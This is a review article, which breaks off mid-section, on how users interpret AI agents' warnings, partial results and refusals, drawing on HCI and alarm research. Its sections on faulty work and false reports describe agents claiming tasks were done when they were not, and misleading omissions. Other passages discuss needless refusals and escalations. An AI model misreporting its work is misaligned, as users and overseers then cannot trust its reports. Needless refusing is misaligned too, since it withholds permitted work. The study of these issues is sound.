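# How users interpret warnings, partial results and refusals from AI agents, and when refusal preserves or erodes trust

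## What an AI agent can say when it falls short, and what trust means

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in several steps and then reports back to the person who asked for it. It combines a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for opening files, running commands or searching the web. People use agents to write and review software, gather information, analyse data and handle administrative work. Agents often do less than they were asked to do, and their responses range from openly admitting this to falsely claiming success. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how users interpret these responses, drawing on older research about pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who trusted their machines too much or too little.

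### One task, six endings

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. One user described an agent that reported finishing a job across fifteen files. The user later discovered that it had not updated one of them: the code contained a function that nothing called.

Suppose an agent has managed fourteen of the files and has trouble with the last. Its final message could take any of these forms.

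| Ending | What the user might read |
|---|---|
| Openly partial result | "I updated fourteen files. I left the fifteenth alone because I could not find where the program uses it." |
| Warning | "I changed all fifteen files but could not test the last one. Check it before you use it." |
| Abstention | "I can't work out what this function should do, so I have not made the change." |
| Policy refusal | "This change would switch off a security control. My rules don't allow that." |
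| Escalation | "The fifteenth file works differently from the rest. Should I change it too?" |
| False "done" | "I updated all fifteen files." |

A partial result is work that covers only part of the request, whether the agent discloses the gap or falsely reports that the work is done. The agent can deliver the same fourteen files in both cases, but the user learns of the gap only in the first. A warning is any statement that an output may be wrong or incomplete, such as the standing line under a chat window about possible mistakes or a note on a single claim or file.

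A refusal is any response that declines to do what the user asked. Researchers use "abstention" more loosely than the table does. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how refusals arise inside models, applies the word to every refusal to answer and sorts the cases by cause: an unclear question, a gap in the model's knowledge, or a conflict with safety and other human values. The cause determines what the user can do next. Someone who asked an unclear question can rephrase it, and someone who hits a gap in the model's knowledge can supply a document or look elsewhere, but neither step helps much when the refusal comes from a rule. It is therefore clearer to keep "abstention" for refusals that come from a lack of knowledge or confidence, and to call a refusal that comes from rules or safety training a "policy refusal". In an experiment reported in *When AI Says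 "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some participants saw abstentions that were a single sentence declining the question. Others also saw a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

Escalation means stopping to ask the user for a decision, or passing the matter to a person. Users complain that agents do this too little and too much. Mittal and colleagues have one category for agents that take consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and another for agents that ask permission when they should have continued. A question that takes ten seconds to answer can hold up the job for an hour if the user is at lunch.

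### Faulty work and false reports

An unfaithful report is an agent's account of its work that claims more than the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) include both claims that go beyond the evidence and claims that the evidence contradicts. They also point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and misdescribe a successful one. Describing a false "done" therefore requires separate terms for faulty work and an unfaithful report.

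*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a narrower version of the idea. E is 1 if the record of the agent's steps supports the conclusion that it completed the task as instructed, and 0 if not. R is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if not. The report is faithful when E = R and unfaithful when E < R. An honest admission of failure is therefore faithful, because both E and R are 0. A report is also faithful if the agent could not open a source, used a different one and told the user. The definition does not depend on whether the agent "meant" to deceive anyone, which is an advantage because there is no settled way to determine that.

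Vague reports are harder to classify. "I've updated the files" gives no number, and whether it strongly implies that all fifteen were updated is a matter of judgement. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, deal with this by sorting reports of incomplete work into three groups: admission, where the agent discloses the gap; omission, where it doesn't mention the gap; and explicit overclaim, where it claims full coverage. They count both omissions and overclaims as misleading. That seems right from the user's side, since neither gives the user a reason to look for the missing file.

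A silent failure is a fault in the delivered work that neither the output nor the visible checks reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such faults into code for a programming experiment. The code broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks on the participant's screen. To find the fault, a participant had to read the code, reason about the requirements or write a test. In a comparison condition, the code was also wrong, but the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem.

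A report can be unfaithful even when the failure produces visible errors. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to repair a program that could not find its database tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit, but its claim about the edit was false, and one restart exposed this. The Reddit user's uncalled function was worse in this respect because the user only found it later.

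### Why finished work is harder to judge than an answer

When a chatbot answers a question, its entire output is on the screen. The reader may not know enough to judge it, but someone who knows the subject may spot a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

An agent's work is mostly outside the message the user reads. Mittal and colleagues describe the change as one from "answering" to "acting". A user who delegates a job also delegates decisions about what the request means, which steps to take, and how to describe the result. Programmers increasingly start an agent, turn to something else and come back to a report. Even a user who knows the subject can't easily tell from the sentence "I updated all fifteen files" whether it is true. They can check by opening all fifteen files, but that means redoing part of the job they delegated to save time.

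Agents may also read the report. As Yang and colleagues note, an agent that resumes the work in a new session depends on records of what earlier sessions did, so a false statement can carry over into everything built on it. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, four-fifths of the runs that left a file review incomplete ended in a misleading report.

### Satisfaction, perceived accuracy, trust and reliance

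Studies of refusals and warnings often announce an effect on "trust" when they have measured something else. Four measures are worth keeping apart.

Satisfaction is how much a user likes a single response, and perceived accuracy is whether the user thinks it is true. In one experiment, Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction by asking "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", on a scale from 1 to 5, and perceived accuracy by asking "How accurate do you think the above answer is?" Participants rated satisfaction for every response but accuracy only for answers, since a refusal makes no claim about the subject that could be right or wrong. Satisfaction is therefore the natural measure for comparing a refusal with an answer, but refusals start at a disadvantage because they leave the user's question unanswered.

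Trust is the belief that a system as a whole will serve the user well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a standard twelve-item scale and cut it to three items for studies that need quick, repeated measurement. A later experiment worded one of the three as "I could trust the AI tool". Nahar and colleagues had participants rate the whole system on thirteen items, including "likable", "competent" and "trustworthy", and the answers to all thirteen rose and fell together. A single score combining them can't show whether refusals made a system seem less trustworthy or merely less pleasant. *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) examined an established questionnaire and found that its items split into two factors, trust and distrust, which suggests that the two are not simply opposites.

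People rely on an output when they act on it. The simplest measure of reliance is the share of outputs that a user accepts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two others from experiments in which people answer first and then see the machine's advice. Switch fraction is how often they drop their own answer for the machine's. Weight of advice is how far they move towards the machine's answer. Someone who guesses 10, sees advice of 20 and settles on 15 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. With an agent, relying on the work might mean putting the fifteen files into use without opening any of them. Dissanayake and colleagues separately recorded how thoroughly participants thought they had checked, what checking they did, and whether they fixed the fault.

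The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Lee and See (2004), whose review *Trust in automation* covered aircraft, ships and factories. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and trust is only one of its causes. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

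### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See open with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See adopt the existing term "misuse" for relying on automation when one should not. They adopt "disuse" for rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. On this view, design should aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

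Trust supports that aim only if it matches what the system can do, which they called calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Trust should also distinguish between the system's functions, because calibration on average isn't enough. A user might reasonably trust an agent to edit files but doubt its claims to have tested them.

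An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can trust a system more while catching fewer of its errors. Participants, 54 to a group, judged answers that they believed an AI system had extracted from science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could consult the full article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third got an explanation written by a language model. The explanation group trusted the answering system most, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.1 for the full-article group, so a product team looking only at trust scores would have picked the explanations. But the explanation group also accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only 70% were correct. The full-article group accepted 71.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the published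 averages imply that the explanation group caught only about two in five of the wrong answers, and the full-article group about three in four.

People may have accepted more answers because they trusted the system more, or they may have concluded that the system was good because they had accepted more of its answers. An acceptance rate of 70% also doesn't prove good judgement, because someone who accepted seven answers in ten at random would have the same rate and let through about 70% of the errors.

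To get round this, some researchers look only at cases where the person and the machine disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. Both measures need the person's own first answer, which makes them awkward to use in research on agents. The user in the fifteen-file case, for example, never made a version of the change to compare with the agent's. Researchers can instead plant faults and see who finds them.

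When an agent declines to answer, users might be less satisfied and even trust it less, but still rely on it more sensibly than before. Whether it should decline in a given case depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to work out when an AI agent should refuse rather than answer, and how a sensible person should respond to repeated warnings. But they have to assume that they know how bad a wrong answer or a refusal would be for the user, and that the user will respond sensibly. Both assumptions may be false for real users.

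Controlled experiments are the best way to find causes because they randomly assign what each participant sees. Nahar and colleagues wrote the replies in advance and had them appear on screen as if typed, so they knew which answers were false and could show the same answers to many people. The setup was less realistic than ordinary use because the participants had not asked the questions and lost nothing if an answer was wrong. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI.

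Votes on live chat are far more numerous and come from people asking their own questions. Each vote records which of two answers someone preferred after reading both, but not whether that answer was true or what the voter did with it.

Audits of agents' reports compare the final message with a log of the agent's actions, so they can show that a claim is false without relying on anyone's memory or opinion. Smyth and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. But these audits involve no users, so they can't show whether a false claim would have fooled anyone.

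Users' accounts reveal kinds of failure that researchers had not thought to test, but they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. People post about what annoys them, and they cannot post about a fault they never noticed. They also forget failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall an agent failing them, only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, though 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had encountered it.

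Field studies follow people whose work depends on the result, usually while several other things are changing. Reported cases have the highest stakes and the worst sampling, because a case becomes public only after somebody catches the error.

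## Theory: when refusing beats answering, and how people learn to treat warnings

Whether an agent should answer depends on how likely it is to be right and on what a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal are each worth to the user. In simple decision theory, the agent should answer when its probability of being right is above a threshold set by those three values. What users learn from a long run of answers, refusals and warnings is harder to work out, and most of the theory on it comes from research on alarms.

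### A threshold for answering

Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right. The user gains b from a right answer, loses c from a wrong one, and loses a from a refusal, because the question is still open and some time has gone. On average, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c and refusing is worth −a. The agent should therefore answer only if

pb − (1 − p)c > −a,

which rearranges to

p > (c − a) / (b + c).

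Suppose b = 1, c = 4 and a = 0.5. A wrong answer then does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and the threshold is 3.5/5, or 0.70. An agent with a 60% chance of being right should abstain. If c is only 1, the threshold drops to 0.25, and the agent should answer even with a 30% chance of being right. If a refusal does as much harm as a wrong answer, the agent should always answer.

*Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects this kind of rule to one that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to classify. With only two possible labels, the more likely one has at least an even chance of being right, so a threshold below 0.5 never leads to a refusal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the version with a = 0 and b = 1 and proposes stating the penalty in a test's instructions. A model told to answer only when it is more than 90% confident would lose 9 points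 for each mistake. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model does best by always guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the points differently but leads to the same decision. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85.

The rule assumes that someone knows how much harm a mistake would do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. Someone asking about a drug dose may be about to take it or writing a novel, and the agent often can't tell which.

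It also assumes that the system can estimate p accurately and acts on that estimate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence in a multiple-choice answer fell below a stated level. Gemma 3 27B, an older open model from Google, was given the same wording as GPT-4o and abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 other wordings, and 13 of them got the model to abstain more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. The same model could therefore answer too readily or abstain often, depending on the wording.

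Training can make the estimate of p worse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding a model only for correct answers often damages its calibration, meaning the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A threshold of 0.70 is of little use if the model is right only 50% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The paper found that adding a second reward for accurate confidence improved both calibration and accuracy.

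The same reasoning applies to parts of a job. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of fourteen files right and a 50% chance with the fifteenth, and the errors are independent. The chance that all fifteen are right is about 24%, so an agent that treated the job as one answer would refuse all of it. An agent that judged each file separately would deliver fourteen and abstain on one. This argument for openly partial results works only if the fourteen files are useful without the fifteenth, and a half-converted program, for example, may not run at all.

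Policy refusals need a different analysis. They usually turn on harm to other people, and a more accurate answer may increase that harm.

### If the user can catch the mistake

The threshold of 0.70 assumes that the user believes every wrong answer. If the user instead notices half of them, and a noticed error causes the same loss as a refusal, the average loss from a wrong answer is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. Replacing 4 with 2.25 lowers the threshold to 1.75/3.25, or about 0.54, so an agent that is 60% likely to be right should now answer.

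The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping b = 1 and a = 0.5. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the losses.

| Loss from an unnoticed wrong answer | User catches no errors | User catches half | User catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The right threshold depends on both the system and how the user can check its answers. With c = 4, the catch rates in the experiment by Irons and colleagues give thresholds of 0.37 for people who had the full article and 0.58 for people who had a generated explanation, so the same system should have abstained more often for the second group.

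Two of the assumptions here are generous. A user who notices an error is often worse off than if the agent had refused, because finding the error took time. The user also has to spend effort checking the right answers. Subtracting 0.2 per answer for checking raises the threshold in the worked example from 0.54 back to 0.60, and at about 0.5 per answer the benefit of checking is almost gone. It is therefore risky to assume a high catch rate for an agent's finished work.

 

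The catch rate also changes with experience. People check less when a system has rarely failed, and they check differently if it warns them about its weaknesses.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). An agent's warning on a correct claim is a false alarm, and its false report of "done" is a miss.

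In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. They adjusted only partly to the warnings' accuracy and kept responding to worthless ones throughout. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, which Meyer developed further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is relaxing when it doesn't. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the warning by not looking for ice while it is off.

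*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance should depend on how often an alarm means a real problem, and reliance on how often silence means that all is well. For example, an agent's report might contain 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. If the agent flags 25 claims and 15 of those are wrong, a flagged claim has a 60% chance of being wrong, and 93% of the unflagged claims are right. An agent that flags claims more readily might flag 60 and catch 18 of the errors. Then 95% of the unflagged claims are right, but a flagged claim has only a 30% chance of being wrong, and the user has more than twice as many to check.

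A standing disclaimer is the extreme case. Because it appears under every answer, it doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong, and a sensible reader who already knows that the system makes mistakes will stop reading it.

In practice, people don't keep the two responses separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm. The others heard a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The false-alarm version caught all 40 failures but also sounded 32 times when nothing had failed. The miss-prone version gave no false alarms but caught only 8 failures. Both were right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the researchers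 told participants which kind of error to expect.

False alarms did more damage than misses. Participants took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm from the false-alarm version, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect one, apparently because they were double-checking the gauge. Across all failures, they took more than twice as long to respond as people with no alarm (1.91 seconds against 0.82). Misses did not reduce compliance, and participants responded in 0.37 seconds when the miss-prone alarm sounded. They also went along with only 5% of its misses, whereas the false-alarm group went along with 35% of the false alarms.

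More surprisingly, false alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, meaning participants' willingness to trust the alarm's silence. The false-alarm version never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even while their alarm was silent, they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. With eight students to a group, one of whom the researchers excluded, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

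Wiczorek and colleagues found the same asymmetry with less extreme alarms. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In every group that tested reliance, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students relied on them when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no reliance when only 75% were. Changing the accuracy of the green cues did not affect how students responded to the red ones. Both kinds of cue were visible and students got feedback after every trial, so the popular explanation that people notice false alarms more than misses can't fully account for the asymmetry. People may also be more afraid of overlooking a threat than of raising a false alarm.

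If this carries over to agents, needless warnings may lead users to spend time rechecking unflagged claims as well as flagged ones. The comparison is imperfect because the students had a gauge or a picture to look at, while an agent's user often has only the report.

### Crying wolf and tuning out

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people stop responding to an alarm because it has been false too often. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote in 1984 that "each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system" (quoted in Weinberger and Felt, *A Week to Remember*, 2016). Habituation is a weaker response to something repeated, and it can set in even if every warning is correct. Better accuracy should help when false alarms have made people disbelieve a warning, but a warning they barely notice because of habituation needs to appear less often or look different.

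Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), tested the effect of a warning's appearance over three weeks. Their 102 participants installed phone apps from an experimental store. About five times per weekday, they saw a screen listing an app's permissions before installing it. Participants were told to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as charging a credit card. Correct rejections fell from 87% to 55% among participants who always saw the same design, and from 87% to 76% among those who saw a changing design. Some of the decline might reflect participants learning to expect harmless screens, since only about a third contained a risky permission. But that was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point gap at the end must come from the design.

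*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, so they heeded most of them. But Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a site's security certificate, the file that a browser uses to confirm the site's identity. The most common certificate error made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. They also clicked through it faster, with about half of the warnings leading to a click-through within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

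Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, but it is also consistent with users visiting the same badly configured site every day and knowing that it is harmless. Weinberger and Felt came closer to a causal test by randomly varying how long Chrome stored a user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome stored the decision only until the end of the session, and 75% when it stored it for three months. Part of that rise may come from how overrides are counted, because a person who would override the same warning every morning is counted once in three months instead of ninety times.

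Other field evidence is more encouraging. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings. People went ahead for many reasons that depended on the situation, and habituation did not stand out as the main failure. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts about aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Many had acted before the alert sounded. They were professionals watching the same aircraft on their own screens, which probably protected them from the effects of false alerts, and few people who delegate work to an agent are in that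 position.

### What users might infer from a refusal

An abstention is like an alarm because it signals that the system can't be trusted on that question, and an answer without a warning is like the alarm staying silent. This comparison leads to two opposite predictions about how abstentions affect users' trust in the answers the system does give.

On one view, users read refusals as a sign that the system is declining questions it would probably get wrong. Suppose a system would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 20, of which it would have got only 5 right. It then answers 80 questions and gets 65 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 81%. A user who understands this should trust each answer more.

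On the other view, users read refusals as a sign of incompetence, which can be reasonable. Imagine a new user who thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system refuses 5% of questions and gets 95% of its answers right, and a weak one refuses 30% and gets 75% right. Before any refusal, the user should expect 85% of the answers to be right. After a single refusal, the odds are six to one that the system is weak, and the expected accuracy falls to about 78%. Refusing selectively makes a system's answers more accurate than they would otherwise be, but a refusal is also evidence that the system is weak.

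The reasonable inference from a refusal therefore depends on what the user already knows about the system. Someone with long experience of it already knows its overall ability well, so they can treat a refusal as information about the question. A newcomer can't yet tell whether a refusal reflects the question or the system's overall ability. The kind of question also matters. A system looks prudent when it refuses to predict next year's share prices but broken when it refuses to name the capital of France.

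The alarm experiments give some support to the pessimistic view. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people may decide the system is error-prone and stop distinguishing false alarms from misses. Needless refusals could have the same effect. But the students in that experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right. A user who gets a refusal rarely finds out what the answer would have been, so they can't easily tell a wise refusal from a needless one.

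To separate the predictions, researchers would have to show two groups identical answers, add refusals for only one group, and compare how people treat the answers. If users infer selection, the group that saw refusals should rate the answers as more accurate, accept more of them and check fewer. This effect should be strongest when the refusals are on questions that look hard. If users infer incompetence, that group should rate the same answers as less accurate, check more of them or go elsewhere, especially after refusals on easy questions. Lower satisfaction would not show which account is right, because a refusal can annoy people under either. A higher acceptance rate would not show better judgement, because users who infer selection and stop checking will also accept the wrong answers that remain.

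## Experiments comparing refusals with wrong answers

Nahar and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this test. All participants judged true and false answers to everyday questions, and four of the five groups also received refusals. The experiment measured how satisfied people were with each type of response and whether refusals changed their opinion of the other answers.

### Satisfaction with truths, falsehoods and refusals

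In February 2026, 599 adults in the United States each worked through 18 questions from TruthfulQA, a test for language models built around popular misconceptions. The questions included what happens if you swallow gum, whether tap water is safe to drink and whether lawyers may lie for their clients. The researchers had two leading models of the time, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write true answers and believable false ones, each two short sentences long. For the question about lawyers, the true answer was that strict ethical rules forbid lying, and the false one was that lawyers may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

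One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. Two groups saw eight true answers, eight false ones and two refusals, and another two saw seven true answers, seven false ones and four refusals. In each pair of groups, one got refusals with a brief reason and the other got refusals without one. The table shows average satisfaction with each kind of response and the average rating of the whole system at the end, all on scales from 1 to 5.

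| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.35 |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Two refusals, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.32 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.21 |
| Four refusals, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.22 |

Every group that saw true answers, false answers and refusals was most satisfied with the true answers and least satisfied with the refusals. People rated true answers as more accurate (about 3.9 out of 5) than false ones (about 3.1), but they were still a full point more satisfied with false answers than with the best-received refusals.

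The published averages show that people preferred an answer of doubtful accuracy to no answer. A rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so participants were on average unsure about the false answers, and some probably believed them. The averages don't show how satisfied people were with answers they had recognised as false, so we can't conclude that people prefer answers they know to be false.

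In a questionnaire at the end, participants viewed refusals in general more favorably. They mostly agreed that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.12 out of 5). Their average response was almost exactly neutral (3.03) on whether they would rather get some answer than none. Apparently people can approve of a system that admits its limits and still be annoyed when it won't answer their question.

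Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare, raising satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. The reasons may also have been less effective because each was only half a sentence long, and people who saw four refusals read the same two reasons twice. The researchers rotated refusals across all the questions, so some reasons could seem implausible, such as being unable to find enough information on swallowing gum. The experiment did not test refusals that answered part of the question or suggested where to look, which might have done better.

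If satisfaction were all that mattered, a model should always answer, however unsure it was, because even an answer certain to be false would satisfy users more than a refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that models trained on people's preferences could therefore learn to guess.

### Rating a response and rating a system

Participants disliked the refusals but did not rate the system much lower because of them. The published averages imply a mean satisfaction of about 2.9 across all 18 responses for people who got four bare refusals, compared with 3.4 for people who got none. Yet these two groups' ratings of the whole system differed by only 0.14 points, and there was no significant difference across the five groups. The no-refusal group rated the system an estimated 0.09 points higher than the other four groups combined, with a margin of error running from a small advantage for refusals to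 a disadvantage of 0.28. Refusals may have harmed the system's reputation somewhat, but less than the satisfaction ratings suggest.

A product team could draw opposite conclusions about refusals from the same users, depending on when it asks them. Refusals would look very damaging if users were asked to rate each response, but their effect might not show up at all in a survey at the end of the session.

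In the same experiment, refusals did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate, as a sign of selectiveness, or less accurate, as a sign of incompetence. Accuracy ratings were about the same in all five groups, for both true and false answers. Participants put the AI's confidence at about 30% when it refused and more than 40 points higher when it answered, but they did not think a system that sometimes refused was any more confident in the answers it did give. They seem to have treated each refusal as information about that one question.

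Participants were right to treat the answers this way, because half were false in every group (nine of 18, eight of 16 or seven of 14). The system was right half the time however often it refused, so its refusals were no guide to the accuracy of its answers. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that refusing automatically makes a system more credible. It can't show whether people would trust a system more if it declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong. They would first have to find out which answers were true, and participants learned that some were false only after they had finished.

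The participants also had nothing to lose from an error, which probably made false answers look better than they would in serious use. They had not asked the questions themselves, and having no real need for an answer may have made refusals look better too.

#### Need for cognitive closure

People differed in ways the averages don't show. Nahar and colleagues used six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," to measure need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly a person wants definite answers and dislikes ambiguity. They expected people with a high need for closure to dislike refusals more, because a refusal leaves the question open.

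People were about 1.9 points less satisfied with individual refusals than with answers, whether their need for closure was low, average or high. Need for closure did make a difference when they rated the whole system. People with a high need (one standard deviation above average) rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. People with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, though this difference could be due to chance.

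People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. The users who most favour a system that always answers may therefore be the ones who most need it to abstain, because having it refuse less would expose them to more errors that they are less likely to spot. Nahar and colleagues suggest keeping the same standard for answering and giving these users fuller explanations and clearer next steps. Their data only modestly support this. Explanations made these users less negative about refusals in general, but did not improve their ratings of the system.

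### Does abstention improve decisions?

Satisfaction and trust don't show whether people end up better informed. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of people's decisions as well as their opinion of the system. The 108 participants in the UK read short phrases in which other people described a laptop or a jacket they wanted, and had to decide which product each phrase described. Twenty phrases were clear, such as one asking for lots of memory, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

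Participants labelled clear and ambiguous phrases with help from supposed software, which suggested the correct label for every clear phrase. On the ambiguous phrases, one group got correct suggestions, one got wrong suggestions and one, the abstention group, got none. The researchers told the abstention group that the software could not reach a decision on some phrases. Participants labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with correct suggestions, 69% with abstention and 42% with wrong suggestions. The 27-point gap between abstention and wrong suggestions was statistically significant, but the seven-point gap between correct suggestions and abstention was not.

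These figures give a rough estimate of how reliable a suggestion must be before it is better than silence. Let q be the share of suggestions that are right. If people respond to each suggestion as the groups above did, their accuracy will be a weighted average of 76% and 42%, and suggestions will beat abstention when

76q + 42(1 − q) > 69,

which means q > 27/34, or about 79%. A system that was right 69% of the time, exactly as good as people working alone, would bring their accuracy down to about 65%.

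Part of the reason is that people working alone already got 69% right, so a correct suggestion could fix only the other 31%, while a wrong one could spoil any of the 69%. If right and wrong suggestions had been equally persuasive, the break-even point would have been 69%, the same as people's own accuracy. But correct suggestions fixed about 23% of the answers that would have been wrong (7 of 31), and wrong suggestions spoiled about 39% of those that would have been right (27 of 69). Wrong suggestions were more persuasive, for reasons Papenmeier and colleagues could not explain, and this raised the break-even point to 79%.

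The 79% break-even point is only a rough guide. With about 36 people in each group, the true accuracy under abstention could easily be three points higher or lower, which would move the break-even point to 88% or 71%. The calculation also assumes that results mix linearly, which would be wrong if people noticed some of the wrong suggestions and became wary of the rest. More importantly, the figure depends on how well people do by themselves. Someone who would get only 30% right alone could gain from much less reliable advice. This matters for agents because people often delegate work they couldn't do themselves, so an agent that abstains leaves them with very little.

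Participants in all three groups rated the software as about equally trustworthy, at 5.78 out of 7 with correct suggestions, 5.72 with abstention and 5.88 with wrong suggestions. Their ratings of its competence and overall performance didn't differ either. Papenmeier and colleagues take this to suggest that abstaining need not damage a system's credibility, and Nahar and colleagues cite the result to support their own finding. But the software with wrong suggestions was wrong on a third of all phrases and still received the nominally highest trust rating, so the trust ratings may not be sensitive enough to show the effects of abstention either.

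The participants could hardly have done better, because the misleading phrases were the ambiguous ones and nobody told them the right answers. Many did not realise how much the suggestions had affected them. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% said the software had not influenced their decisions, although the group's accuracy was 27 points lower than with no suggestions.

### How abstention affects later advice

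Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people listen to advice from an AI that abstains on some questions. They analysed results from 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 or which credit card to choose. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's response, and then kept their choice or changed it. The advice always favoured a good option.

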